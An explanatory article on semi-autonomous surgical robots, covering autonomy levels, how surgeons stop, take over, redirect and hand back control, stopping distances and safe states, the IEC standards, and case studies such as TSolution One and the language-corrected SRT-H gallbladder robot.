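# Surgeon takeover of semi-autonomous surgical robots: stopping, redirecting and recording changes of control

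## What is semi-autonomous surgery, and when does control change hands?

With most surgical robots, the surgeon makes every movement and the machine reproduces it at the tip of an instrument inside the patient's body. A few robots can do part of an operation by themselves, such as milling a bone to fit an implant or cutting away prostate tissue along a planned path. In semi-autonomous surgery, the robot performs some steps by itself under the supervision of a surgeon, who approves each step beforehand, watches while it runs, and intervenes if it goes wrong.

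An intervention of that kind is usually a control transition, meaning any change in who or what commands the instruments, including a halt. Most robots in operating theatres still do nothing on their own, so they have little control to hand over.

### Teleoperation

In teleoperation, the surgeon moves the instruments through a console, and the robot makes no movement of its own. The surgeon watches video from a camera inside the body and works a pair of hand controls, which the robot's arms follow. The best-known example is the da Vinci system, from the US company Intuitive Surgical. Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* as a leader-follower system that performs no task automatically.

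In local teleoperation, the console is in the same operating room as the robot's arms. In remote teleoperation, it is outside that room, at any distance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which clears medical devices for sale, makes this distinction in a September 2026 draft guidance that excludes both remote and autonomous robots, according to *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems*, a summary by the insurer Medmarc.

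Much new hardware is still purely teleoperated. In July 2026 UC San Diego's *Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery* announced a preclinical trial in which surgeons controlled two humanoid robots to remove a gallbladder. A month earlier Chen (2026), in *Milestones for China's medical AI as robot wins EU nod*, reported European clearance for Toumai, a teleoperated robot from the Chinese company Shanghai MicroPort MedBot. MedBot has also run Toumai in an animal with no surgeon at the controls, so autonomy depends more on the software and the mode in use than on the model of robot.

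### Levels of autonomy from 0 to 5

Engineers grade a surgical robot's level of autonomy from 0 (none) to 5 (full), according to how much of the task the robot decides and performs. They adapted this scale from self-driving vehicles. The grade is based on a more detailed scheme from the International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards body. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* (2022) explains that the scheme divides a system's work into four functions: generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. In robotic bone milling, for example, software generates a plan from the patient's anatomy, the surgeon approves it, the robot executes it, and the surgeon monitors the cutting.

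The counts in the table come from Lee and colleagues and cover robots with FDA clearances between 2015 and December 2023.

| Level | What the robot does | Surgical example | Cleared robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no autonomy | Nothing by itself | Surgery with hand-held instruments | Not on the review's scale |
| 1: robot assistance | Moves under the surgeon's continuous control | da Vinci | 42 |
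| 2: task autonomy | Runs a preset action for one task | AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a waterjet | 4 |
| 3: conditional autonomy | Generates a plan for the individual patient and carries it out after approval | TSolution One, which mills bone for hip and knee implants | 3 |
| 4: high autonomy | Performs a procedure with little human intervention | Laser eye surgery, on one reading of the scale | 0 |
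| 5: full autonomy | Operates with no human involvement | None | 0 |

The boundaries between levels are not sharp. Taken literally, the definitions place plain teleoperation at Level 0, because the robot makes no movement of its own, but Lee and colleagues put it at Level 1, as do Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026) in *Surgery 4.0*.

These two groups disagree about bone milling. Lee and colleagues grade it at Level 3 because the robot's software produces a plan that the surgeon must review and accept. Gumbs and colleagues grade it at Level 4, along with laser surgery to correct eyesight, because a machine removes the tissue once the surgeon has set the parameters, though they concede that this autonomy is programmed rather than learned. Lee's group is grading mainly by who makes the decisions and Gumbs's group by who makes the cut. Under either grade, somebody has to be able to stop the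 robot while it is removing bone.

A level does not measure danger either. Lee and colleagues point out that risk depends on the procedure, and their Level 3 group includes both a robot that mills joints and one that harvests hair follicles. A level also describes a whole operation poorly, because the same robot may follow the surgeon's hands for ten minutes, perform one step alone, and then follow the surgeon's hands again.

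### How many such robots are in use

Lee and colleagues screened 37,981 records from three FDA databases and identified 49 surgical robots. Of these, 42 (86%) were at Level 1, four (8%) at Level 2 and three (6%) at Level 3. The Level 2 robots are AquaBeam, the Senhance system for keyhole surgery, the CorPath GRX for work inside blood vessels, and TMINI, a hand-held tool for knee surgery that compensates for movements of the surgeon's hand. The Level 3 robots are TSolution One, the Mona Lisa robot for prostate biopsy and the ARTAS iX for hair transplants. None of these three sews or handles soft tissue inside the abdomen, so *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* (2026) is mistaken when it gives suturing and tissue manipulation as examples of what Level 3 robots can do.

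The count is limited because it covers only one country, a single researcher did the manual screening, and it includes designs on the market but does not show how many operations each performs. Only 19 of the 49 robots had clinical test data with their submissions, including all three at Level 3 and three of the four at Level 2.

Nobody appears to have repeated the count by autonomy level since December 2023. Later evidence suggests that teleoperated robots have gained more uses, with no apparent jump in the autonomy of cleared robots. Quast notes in *No Hands on Deck*, a law firm's article, that the FDA cleared the newest da Vinci model for several heart procedures in January 2026. In August 2026, Gumbs and colleagues still placed most of what is called robotic surgery at Level 1.

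### Where autonomy stands in late 2026

Research is ahead of commercial products, but little of it has reached patients. *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* (Colan, Davila and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 32 studies of robots that assist a surgeon autonomously. About 70% were about steering the camera, and most of the rest were about tasks such as pulling tissue taut or suctioning blood. Researchers tested 62% of the systems on artificial models, 19% in simulation and 19% on tissue outside the body. The absence of patients is partly because the reviewers searched for roughly these kinds of studies, but they also conclude that most of the technology remains pre-clinical.

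The most direct recent evidence from patients comes from cataract surgery, which replaces the eye's clouded lens with an artificial one. In October 2025, surgeons performed the first ten robotic cataract operations in humans using Polaris, a robot from the US company Horizon Surgical Systems. Polaris combines a three-dimensional camera with optical coherence tomography, which uses light to image the layers of the eye in cross-section. Software identifies the tissues in these images and guides the robot's arms.

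Guttman Krader reports in *A New Era in Cataract Surgery* that the surgeon, Uday Devgan, controlled the robot throughout five of the ten operations. The other five combined surgeon control with surgeon supervision, which Devgan compares to sitting in a car on autopilot, so control must have changed hands at least once in each. These five operations are close to the situation that matters for takeover, but the public account of them gives little detail. Guttman Krader does not say which steps the robot ran, how often the surgeon intervened or how long a change of control took.

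Devgan reported excellent vision and no complications, and UCLA Samueli's *UCLA Research Leads to World’s First Robotic-Assisted Cataract Surgery*, which names David Lozano Giral as a second operating surgeon, also mentions no adverse events. But ten patients are far too few to reveal an uncommon failure. Horizon announced the results on 8 October, so if every operation took place that month, follow-up lasted a week at most. Devgan was also part of the company's team. By June 2026 Horizon had made the machine smaller and added a second arm that works inside the eye, so the robot now under development differs from the one in the study. In CataractCoach's *World’s First Robotic Cataract Surgery* (2025), Devgan stressed that Polaris was investigational and had no FDA approval.

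MedBot's experiment involved more autonomy, but it was done on a pig, and the evidence comes from the company itself. The Daily Tribune's *Chinese Robot Makes History by Completing Autonomous Surgery Without Human Intervention* relays a company statement that Toumai carried out a bile duct operation on a 30 kg pig without human intervention on 24 December 2025. The robot ran on Neuron, an AI model that MedBot had trained on 23,000 recorded operations, according to Quast. Firstpost's *China’s AI robot pulls off complex surgery on pig* (2026) reports that the robot completed 88% of the steps at the first attempt and corrected itself on the others.

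That percentage is hard to interpret because neither Firstpost nor Quast gives the number of steps or describes the failed attempts. A failure could be a missed grasp of loose tissue or a misplaced clip on a duct, which would be more serious. Quast, writing in early 2026, found no peer-reviewed paper on the operation, so the results are best treated as unconfirmed. MedBot is not approved to use the system autonomously in people.

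Other robots had already operated autonomously on living animals before MedBot. STAR, a robot from Johns Hopkins University, operated on a live pig in 2022, according to the *Ars Technica* article *Experimental surgery performed by AI-driven surgical robot*. In August 2025 the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK) reported that its system had pulled back tissue, picked up gauze and clipped a blood vessel in a live animal. MedBot can claim to be the first to perform nearly a whole operation on a living animal in one run. The Johns Hopkins group had done this earlier in 2025 with a system called SRT-H, but only on gallbladders outside the body.

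The largest public programme aims to develop robots that can operate without a surgeon's hands. In August 2026 the US Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) named seven teams that will share up to $175.3 million over five years. Four are building robots for thrombectomy, in which a doctor threads a thin tube through the blood vessels to the brain and pulls out the clot that is causing a stroke. A fifth is building a simulation for testing those robots, and the other two are developing miniature robots that travel inside the body. Siemens Healthineers (2026) announced an award of up to $31.1 million, which may be the largest single award made public.

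After 24 months the teams must show autonomous capabilities in a benchtop or biological model, and after 60 months a fully autonomous intervention in a realistic model, an animal or a human cadaver. These milestones are more modest than the programme's aim, and none requires a patient. ARPA-H wants thrombectomy to be available far from specialist centres, which complicates takeover. A hospital that needs the robot because it has no specialist also has nobody on site who could finish the procedure by hand.

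### Four ways control can change

Control can change in four ways: the surgeon halts the robot, the surgeon takes over, the robot requests a takeover, or the surgeon hands control back to the robot. Gallbladder removal shows where each might occur. The surgeon works through small cuts in the abdomen, using one instrument to lift the gallbladder and another to clear the tissue around the cystic duct, which drains the gallbladder, and the cystic artery, which supplies it with blood. The surgeon clips and cuts both, peels the gallbladder off the liver and takes it out. Above all, the surgeon must avoid mistaking the main bile duct for the cystic duct and cutting it.

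Suppose a robot performs these steps on a human patient while a surgeon watches at the console. This is hypothetical, since the autonomous gallbladder experiments so far have used pigs or pig organs.

The robot has cleared the duct and is moving a clip towards it. The surgeon thinks the duct looks too wide and presses stop. This is a halt, in which the robot stops its own motion and the surgeon decides what happens next. The robot enters a safe state, which its designers chose to do the patient the least harm. Here that probably means holding still with the gallbladder lifted, because opening the grasper would drop tissue across the view. Nobody is now moving the instruments. If the surgeon had instead told the robot to place the clip further along, and it had continued the task, that would have been redirection, and control would not have changed.

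Later a clip slips off the artery and blood fills the view. Stopping the robot won't stop the bleeding, so the surgeon has to take the hand controls, find the vessel and grip it. This is a takeover, which means any case in which the surgeon takes direct control from the robot, whoever prompted it. How well a takeover goes depends partly on the surgeon's situational awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it, and foreseeing what comes next.

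The robot can also prompt a change of control. Smoke from the cutting instrument may cloud the camera, or inflammation may have stuck the duct to its surroundings so that the software cannot tell them apart. Penza, Koskinopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical awareness and autonomy in robot-assisted surgery*, argue that robotic assistants should be able to recognize when their information is too poor to support an action. The robot then issues a takeover request, which signals the surgeon to take control. The robot still controls the instruments until the surgeon starts working the controls by hand. The time between the request and the start of manual control is the takeover time. Whether it is acceptable depends on the time budget, which is the time available before harm occurs if nobody intervenes. The time budget may be minutes when the camera is clouded and the instruments are at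 rest, but it is much shorter when an artery is bleeding.

Once the surgeon has secured the artery and cut the duct, the robot could peel the gallbladder from the liver. The return of control from the surgeon to the robot is a handback. It needs as much care as a takeover because there are new clips, and the tissue and instruments have moved since the robot was last in control. The software has to register those changes before the robot moves again. The surgeon also needs an unmistakable sign when the robot becomes active. Otherwise, both may act on the same tissue, or neither may act.

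## How does a surgeon stop a moving robot and take control of it?

When the surgeon gives a stop command, the controller registers it and leaves its automatic mode, then the arm slows down and the instruments settle into a safe state. If the surgeon then wants to operate by hand, the hand controls must match the instruments before the two are connected.

### Giving the command

A foot pedal leaves both hands free, but consoles also have pedals for the camera and for electrical cutting, and a surgeon in a hurry can press the wrong one. A button on a hand-held control is harder to confuse with others, but it only helps if the surgeon can reach it.

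The da Vinci also has a sensor beside its viewer that detects the surgeon's head. When the surgeon looks up, the instruments stop following the hand controls. On a semi-autonomous robot, a similar sensor could let the robot move only while somebody is at the viewer, though it would also stop the robot whenever the surgeon turned to speak to a nurse.

The robot could also treat any movement of the hand controls as a takeover. A worried surgeon will probably reach for them anyway, but an accidental knock would also trigger a takeover. Voice commands are another option, and surgeons used them in the 1990s to steer AESOP, a robotic camera holder. Speech works well enough for a camera, but it is a poor choice as the only way to stop a blade, because saying "stop" takes a few tenths of a second and the software then has to recognise the word over the noise of the operating theatre.

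Designers can also make the robot move only while the surgeon holds down a pedal or switch, and stop when the surgeon lets go. This protects the patient if the surgeon leaves the console, but a surgeon can keep a foot on the pedal without paying attention.

The person who stops the robot does not have to be the surgeon. Chinzei (2019), in *Safety of Surgical Robots and IEC 80601-2-77*, points out that a surgeon watching the picture from inside the body cannot see the robot's arms outside it. The international safety standard for surgical robots, whose drafting group Chinzei led, therefore lets an assistant or nurse watch the arms and react if they are about to trap or strike someone. That person may not know what the instruments are holding, so the robot's response to the stop has to be safe whatever they are holding.

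### Pause, protective stop and emergency stop

A pause is a routine interruption that lets the surgeon, for example, wash away debris or look at the tissue from another angle. The motors stay powered and the controller keeps the plan and its place in it, so the robot can carry on from the same point.

The standard IEC 80601-2-77 (IEC, 2019) defines a protective stop as an interruption that stops motion to control a risk while leaving the system able to resume. A person or the software can trigger it. It can also switch off energy to the instruments, such as the current in a cutting tool. A surgeon's pause could therefore count as a protective stop if the surgeon paused because of danger.

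When the software stops the robot, the surgeon may have to find out why before deciding what to do. For example, Carnegie Mellon University's *System Implementation* describes a prototype for drilling into the knee that pauses if its camera loses track of points on the bone.

An emergency stop cuts the power. The Carnegie Mellon University prototype has a button that does this for the drill. An emergency stop is needed because a pause depends on the controller, which may be what has failed. However, a motor without power cannot hold anything in place. Many robot arms have brakes that clamp shut when the power fails, but the motors that close an instrument's jaws may have none, so the grip can slacken. Restarting also takes longer than after a pause, because the robot may have to re-establish its position relative to the patient. Some factory machines avoid part of the problem by braking to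 a controlled stop before cutting the power.

### How far the instrument travels before it stops

No arm stops instantly. If the tip is moving at speed *v*, the system takes time *t* to respond, and the arm then slows at a steady rate *a*, the distance travelled after the command is:

distance = v·t + v² / (2a)

In an illustrative case, an instrument tip is moving at 10 mm/s when the surgeon commands a stop. The system takes 0.05 s to respond, then slows the tip at 100 mm/s². The tip covers 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 mm during the delay and 10² / (2 × 100) = 0.5 mm while braking, so it travels 1.0 mm in total and stops 0.15 s after the command. These figures exclude the surgeon's reaction time, during which the tip is still moving at full speed.

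Braking distance grows with the square of the arm's speed. At 20 mm/s the same arm would travel 3.0 mm before stopping, and at 5 mm/s it would travel just under 0.4 mm. Slowing the robot near a major blood vessel is therefore a simple way to make the stop control more useful. Harder braking also shortens the distance, but it can make a long, thin instrument flex and jerk the tissue it is holding.

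The controller's calculations probably account for little of the delay. Robotic control systems usually repeat their cycle of measuring and correcting 100 to 1,000 times a second, according to *Rethinking Autonomous Surgery* (Battaglia, Boehm and colleagues, 2021), so a delay of 0.05 s lasts 5 to 50 cycles. Slow cameras, communication links and filters that smooth noisy signals are more likely causes.

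Whether a millimetre of travel matters depends on what is in the robot's path. A robot milling bone along a correct path would only remove bone that was due to come out, but if a ligament has slipped into the path, the same movement could damage it.

### Why a stop is not always safe

Factories have traditionally kept dangerous robots apart from people, as Chinzei notes, so stopping one usually makes the area safe. A surgical robot is already inside the patient, who is under anaesthetic and cannot pull away. Stopping it may also interrupt something the patient needs its instruments to keep doing.

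A designer can choose among three main safe states, in which the instrument holds still, releases its grip, or withdraws from the tissue. The table shows the probable effect of each with three common tools. It is based on reasoning about what the tools do, because comparative trials in patients are lacking.

| Tool in use | Hold still | Release | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bur or blade cutting tissue | Safe only if the cutter stops too, because a spinning or hot tip goes on doing damage | Does not apply | Takes the edge away from the tissue, but may cut something on the way out |
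| Clamp holding a vessel closed | Keeps the vessel closed for as long as the grip lasts | Lets the vessel bleed | May tear the vessel, and lets it bleed |
| Retractor lifting an organ | Keeps the view clear, but long pressure can injure the organ | Drops the organ across the view, perhaps onto another instrument | May drag the organ along before dropping it |

Holding still is the best default for a clamp or a retractor, but when tissue moves, as it does with every breath, a rigid instrument pulls on it and can harm it. One solution is to let the arm give slightly under force while keeping its grip.

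The choice is less clear for cutting tools. With the NAVIO handpiece for partial knee replacement, the surgeon moves the tool by hand and the system disables the cutter outside the planned area. *A novel handheld robotic-assisted system for unicompartmental knee arthroplasty* describes one setting in which the cutter retracts into a guard and another in which it slows and then stops at the boundary. Retraction takes the cutter away from the tissue, and it works here because the cutter has to travel only a short way. Withdrawing a whole instrument through a crowded abdomen would be much riskier.

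When a robot with several arms is cutting, clamping and retracting at once, a stop should halt the cutter and leave the clamp and retractor as they are. To do this, the controller must track what each instrument is doing, and the robot must still have power. An emergency stop that cuts all power can stop the cutter but also loosen the clamp, so it should not be the surgeon's only way to stop the robot.

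### Lining up the hand controls

While the robot works alone, its instruments move but the surgeon's handles usually stay where they were, so at takeover a handle and its instrument may point in different directions. If the controller then made the instrument copy the handle's direction, the tip would swing round to match. With the tip 10 mm beyond the instrument's wrist joint and a 30° difference between the two directions, the tip would move about 5 mm, five times the stopping distance in the earlier example.

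Position is the easier mismatch to solve. The controller can record where the handle and the tip are when they are connected, then apply only the handle's later movements to the tip. The da Vinci's clutch pedal works this way, letting surgeons move their hands to a more comfortable place without moving the instruments.

A difference in direction is harder to ignore, because surgeons expect an instrument on the screen to point the same way as their hand. Motors can turn the handle to match the instrument, or the surgeon can turn it until the difference is small enough.

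The grip has to match too. If the robot is holding an artery shut while the surgeon's fingers are apart on the handle, connecting the handle to the robot would open the jaws and start the bleeding again. A safe design would make the surgeon close the handle first.

These checks take time, and surgeons have the least time to spare in an emergency. Motorized handles could turn with the instruments while the robot is working, so that they are already aligned if the surgeon needs them, though the surgeon would still have to match the grip.

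### Abrupt and gradual transfer

In an abrupt transfer, full control passes from the robot to the surgeon in an instant, so it is always clear who is in control. However, the switch can cause a jolt if the surgeon's hand and the robot are moving at different speeds. Halting the robot first removes most of that risk, because both are then at rest.

An abrupt transfer also needs rules about who can make it. In *Flip Co-op*, a mathematical study with a path-following vehicle as its example, Banik and Hovakimyan (2025) give the human more authority than the software. Control passes from the human to the software only if both choose it. The human can take control back without the software's agreement, but the attempt succeeds only with a certain probability, because the model treats human intent as uncertain. In surgery, engineers would have to make that probability as close to 1 as possible.

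Some designs would switch control without a request from the surgeon. The patent application *Robotic Surgical System With Slingshot Prevention* (USPTO.report) describes a controller that puts the arm into manual mode when the tool leaves its planned path. This could be dangerous if nobody were holding the arm. The application does not show that any product works this way.

In a gradual transfer, the controller mixes the two sets of commands:

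v = (1 − α)·v_robot + α·v_surgeon

Here *v* is the velocity that the controller commands at the instrument tip, *v_robot* is the velocity set by the robot's own program, and *v_surgeon* is the velocity that the surgeon commands through the handles. α (alpha) is the surgeon's share of control, from 0 when the robot is working alone to 1 when the takeover is complete. Velocity includes direction, so the two commands can partly or wholly cancel out. If the robot is moving right at 4 mm/s and the surgeon pulls left at 4 mm/s, the tip stands still at α = 0.5. At α = 0.25 it still moves right, at 2 mm/s.

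*Earth to Moon Bilateral Teleoperation for Lunar Assembly* (Dinc, Heidersberger and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule for a robot arm designed to build structures on the Moon. The controller sets α according to how fast the operator moves the hand control, and a filter smooths changes in α. The robot continues its task while the operator's hand is still, and the operator gains control by moving that hand.

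That arrangement would need to change before anyone used it in an operation. A surgeon who has just gripped a bleeding artery wants to keep still, but under the lunar rule a still hand brings α back to zero, so the robot would resume its program while gripping the artery. A surgical version could avoid this accidental handback by keeping α at 1 after a takeover until the surgeon deliberately returns control.

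Mixing two sensible commands can also produce a bad one. If the robot is steering to the left of a blood vessel and the surgeon wants to pass to the right, an even mixture may steer the robot straight into the vessel. Banik and Hovakimyan raise a related problem. Some systems set the mixture by estimating what the human wants, so they depend heavily on that estimate being correct.

Blending control gradually also lets the robot move farther before the surgeon has full control. If α rises steadily from 0 to 1 over half a second while the robot's program keeps commanding 10 mm/s, the robot contributes 2.5 mm of movement, compared with 1.0 mm for a complete stop in the earlier example. Blending therefore seems better suited to small corrections than to emergencies, where halting the robot and then switching control all at once is safer if the patient can wait.

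Surgical studies offer little evidence to settle the choice. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* argues that a robot should hand over control safely and as quickly as possible when the surgeon wants to take over. It also notes that studies of automated surgical tasks rarely assess this handover.

### TSolution One, a robot that mills bone under supervision

TSolution One, a robot made by the US company THINK Surgical that has been used on patients, shows how stopping and resuming work. The surgeon plans the operation on a three-dimensional model built from a CT scan. During a knee replacement, the surgeon opens the joint, pins the leg rigidly to the robot and touches a series of landmarks on the bone with a probe. This last step, called registration, matches the position of the real bone to the plan. The surgeon then starts the robot, which mills the thigh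 bone and shin bone to fit the implant.

The surgeon can stop the milling at any time with a button on a hand-held control. The FDA summary reproduced in Innolitics' *TSolution One Total Knee Application* (2019) describes this button as mechanically latched, which means that after a brief press it stays in the stop position until somebody releases the latch.

*THINK surgical TSolution-One® (Robodoc) total knee arthroplasty* (Liow, Chin and colleagues, 2017), an account based on patients in Singapore, reports that the robot cannot distinguish between types of tissue and follows the planned path through whatever is there. The surgeon has to hold ligaments and other soft tissue clear of the cutter, or stop the robot before it reaches them, so it makes sense to keep the button close. *Does Resident Rotation Affect the Learning Curve of Active Robotic TKA?* describes surgeons doing the same during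 knee operations with a newer milling robot.

TSolution One also stops by itself if the bone moves. The surgeon then uses the registration system to recover the bone's position and resumes the operation, according to HospiMedica's *Robotic Platform Automates TKR Bone Preparation*. The FDA summary describes the system using two markers for this. Without the correction, every later cut would be out of place by as much as the bone had moved.

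Some stops are harder to resolve. Liow and colleagues report that errors are common when the software calculates that the knee is outside the cutter's reach, and that a company employee has to be present to help correct them. The robot has no console for guiding the cutter, so a surgeon who doesn't resume has to finish with conventional instruments. The Singapore surgeons abandoned the robot in 10% of their patients, and Liow's group cites another report of a rate as high as 22%. These figures come from older versions of the system and may not apply to the one the FDA cleared for knees in 2019.

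The trial behind that clearance involved 115 patients, none of whom had any of the seven complications that the researchers chose as their main measure of safety. The leg's alignment was more than 3° off the plan in 13.0% of cases, compared with 32% in earlier studies of manual surgery. This suggests that supervised milling can work well, though the comparison was with historical patients and the main measures did not include how quickly or reliably surgeons stopped the robot.

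A laboratory study, *Bone Cuts Accuracy of a System for Total Knee Arthroplasty* (Cosendey, Stanovici and colleagues, 2021), leaves the same gap. Three surgeons used TSolution One on 30 artificial knees, and every cutting error was under 3 mm and 3°. The artificial knees had no soft tissue to protect, so the surgeons had much less reason to intervene.

It is unclear how widely hospitals still use the robot. The FDA cleared another version of the knee system in April 2021, according to Innolitics' *TSolution One Total Knee Application* (2021), and a version of TMINI, the company's hand-held robot, in July 2024. The *Tsolution One Surgical System* entry in AccessGUDID, the US device database, lists one of the planning workstations as no longer in commercial distribution, but this does not show whether the whole system is still distributed.

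### What the two IEC documents say

IEC 80601-2-77 was the first international safety standard specifically for surgical robots. It covers teleoperated robots and machines such as TSolution One, and it assumes that the surgeon keeps some control or supervision. IEC avoids the word "robot" in the standard's title, partly because regulators felt the word implied that the machine was performing the operation.

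The standard's two central performance requirements cover the information the surgeon needs and the robot's control of its instruments. A manufacturer must ensure that there is no unacceptable risk if either gets worse. A clouded camera would fall under the first requirement, and an arm that drifts or stops late under the second. For robotic keyhole surgery, Chinzei describes a division of responsibility in which the operator watches the movement continuously and the robot must stop quickly on request.

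The standard also has annexes on calculating stopping performance and on the differences between an emergency stop and a protective stop. IEC labels both as informative, so they offer guidance but add no requirements.

The 2019 edition has no requirements specific to robots with some autonomy. Chinzei, writing from the final draft, explains that the field needed more experience before making such rules mandatory. IEC (2023) has since amended the standard, which is now due for revision.

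The other document, IEC TR 60601-4-1, is a technical report that deals directly with autonomy and is not mandatory. IEC (2017) intended it to help manufacturers manage risk and design usable controls for medical equipment with a "degree of autonomy". It grades that degree by the four functions behind the 0-to-5 scale. An annex offers several grading methods, but Chinzei notes that it gives no way to convert a grade from one method to another.

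The grade, like the 0-to-5 levels, does not measure risk, and Chinzei considers this one of the report's most important messages. But autonomy can cause familiar kinds of harm in new ways. For example, the operator may lose track of what the machine is doing, as has happened in fatal aviation accidents. The report therefore has sections on the operator's situational awareness and reaction time, and on whether the operator can detect a malfunction in a more autonomous machine.

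## How can a surgeon redirect the robot without taking over?

Redirection suits small changes that don't justify a takeover, such as moving a clip slightly further along the duct. The surgeon can edit the plan before the robot moves, correct the robot in words while it moves, or push on the instrument the robot is driving. Almost all the evidence comes from simulation, artificial models and animal tissue outside the body, plus one small experiment on live rabbits.

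### Approving or editing the plan

A surgeon can approve a whole bone-milling plan in advance because bone keeps its shape. Soft tissue shifts with every breath and pull, so a plan for the gallbladder or bowel soon goes out of date, and the surgeon has to approve it in smaller pieces.

A surgeon can show the robot where to act, which avoids the ambiguity of words such as "left" and "higher". In *Supervised Mixture-of-Experts for Surgical Grasping and Retraction* (2026), the surgeon indicates a point on the bowel and the robot grasps it there. The researchers also tested points on an artificial bowel outside the positions in the training data, to check that the robot was following the surgeon's cue rather than returning to familiar positions.

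The surgeon can also approve one phase at a time. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026) describes a robot that removed the appendix from live rabbits. The surgeon positioned the instruments, handed over control and pressed a key to indicate the current phase to the software. The robot finished the task in three of the four animals, after 14.7 to 34.2 seconds in control. In the fourth, a safety check on the arm's joints stopped it at the handover, before it reached tissue. With the key, the surgeon could influence the order and timing of the phases but not the path of the instruments, and the short runs left little time to change anything else.

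Navab and Jiang (2026) go further in *Dyadic Partnership(DP)*, proposing a robot that would display alternative plans with the expected outcome and uncertainty of each. The surgeon and robot would agree on one before acting. They report no experiment testing this concept, and they note that current AI video models can produce realistic pictures of surgery that misrepresent the consequences of an action. A surgeon might therefore approve a plan because of a convincing picture of something that won't happen.

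### How SRT-H turns words into motion

SRT-H, from Johns Hopkins University, is the best-documented surgical robot that accepts corrections in language. Kim, Chen and colleagues built it from two AI models, which they call policies (*SRT-H*, 2025). The high-level policy chooses the next step and expresses it in words, which the low-level policy turns into movements of a da Vinci robot.

In *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, every three seconds the high-level policy processes the five latest images from the camera inside the surgical field. It produces a task instruction (such as "place second clip on left tube"), a corrective instruction (such as "move right arm to the right") and a flag showing whether a correction is needed. The low-level policy receives the corrective instruction if the flag is true and the task instruction otherwise. It uses that instruction and the camera images, including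 close-ups from cameras on the instruments, to generate about two seconds of motion.

The project website for *SRT-H* (2025) shows the clip applier closing in on both tubes when it should clip only one. In such a case, the flag turns true and the low-level policy receives a correction that moves the arm away from the second tube. Once the instrument is back in a good position, the flag turns false and the robot tries again to place the clip.

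Both policies learned by imitating people. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 18,000 demonstrations on gallbladders from 34 pigs, totalling about 20 hours. Two research assistants without clinical backgrounds operated the robot after a surgical resident trained them. They also recorded recoveries, in which they deliberately started with an instrument in the wrong place and then corrected its position. The flag was true for these recordings and false for the others, so the low-level policy learned to connect corrective instructions with recovery movements.

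A surgeon can correct the robot by giving the low-level policy an instruction in words, in place of the one it would otherwise get from the high-level policy. If the surgeon says "move the left gripper closer to me", the arm adjusts and the robot then carries on with the task. During development, people corrected the robot this way as it ran, and the team used those corrections to train the high-level policy further.

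However, the high-level policy can choose from only 18 types of corrective movement. A surgeon who says "hold the duct more gently" may get no useful response, because the robot was probably never trained on a demonstration that pairs those words with a movement.

### What the gallbladder tests measured

Kim and colleagues tested SRT-H on eight pig gallbladders, all outside the body, that were not in its training data. The robot performed only the clipping and cutting part of a gallbladder removal. In 17 steps, it had to place three clips each on the duct and the artery and cut through both.

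SRT-H completed all 17 steps on all eight gallbladders, and nobody had to correct it. It did pause for a person to load clips and change tools. ZME Science reports that it corrected itself six times per procedure on average. The mistakes were small, such as missing a grasp or overshooting with the clip applier.

*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reports that the high-level policy predicted the next step with 97% accuracy, the need for a correction with 95% and the right correction with only 70%. The system could still have succeeded eight times because the policy can try again three seconds later. Retrying is good enough when the first attempt does no damage, but a wrong movement beside a bleeding artery could do harm in less than three seconds.

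To find out which parts of the design mattered, the team ran ablations, meaning tests with one component removed:

- Without corrective instructions, the low-level policy received only task instructions.
- Without wrist cameras, the robot lost its close-up views.
- Without the extra training on live corrections, the high-level policy had only the original demonstrations to learn from.
- Without the two-level structure, a single model went directly from images to motion.

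The team compared these versions on success rate, duration and ability to recover from errors, and concluded that the two-level structure improves recovery. This is evidence that language helps the robot correct itself.

Eight runs without an intervention don't show how well a surgeon can correct the robot. To measure that, researchers would have to interrupt the robot at chosen moments and record how often it interpreted the correction properly, how quickly it responded and whether the instrument ended up where the surgeon wanted it. Eight runs are also too few to establish reliability, because a robot that fails on 30% of gallbladders would still have about a 6% chance of completing eight in a row.

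The conditions were also favourable. For the training data, the team first cleared the tissue around the duct and artery, and excluded about 10% of specimens because of abnormal anatomy, such as an artery that crossed the duct. If they chose the test specimens in the same way, SRT-H was never tested on the anatomy most likely to make a surgeon step in. Healthcare in Europe's *Robotic surgery performed on a realistic model of a gallbladder* reports that the researchers made some tests harder by changing the robot's starting position and adding a blood-like dye. But dye only changes how the tissue looks, whereas real bleeding can hide a vessel completely.

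In a small comparison with one surgeon, SRT-H was also about 41% slower. Axel Krieger, the study's senior author, said in Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025) that the team ran it slowly so that people could intervene. A faster robot would leave the surgeon less time to notice a problem and speak.

### Announcing the next action

A surgeon can redirect the robot earlier if they know what it is about to do. In a November 2025 interview with Medical Design Briefs, Krieger described a robot that announces its next action, for example "I will now place the clip on the artery". The surgeon can confirm the action or answer "No, clip the duct first."

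The interview calls the robot STAR, but it describes the SRT-H study, which tested two levels of software on eight pig gallbladders. STAR is the same laboratory's older robot, which needed specially marked tissue and followed a predetermined plan, according to The Robot Report.

Announcements suit SRT-H because the high-level policy already produces its instructions in words. The surgeon hears the instruction that will drive the movement, rather than an explanation generated afterwards. But "place second clip on left tube" doesn't specify where on the tube the clip will go, so a surgeon could agree with the instruction and still object to the movement. Marking the intended spot on the screen would help.

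Krieger's example is also harder for the robot than it sounds. In the training recordings, the left tube always came first, and the tasks were named for the left and right tubes, not the duct and artery. The left tube was usually, but not always, the duct. To obey "clip the duct first", the software would have to recognise which tube is the duct, and might then have to work in an order that nobody had demonstrated.

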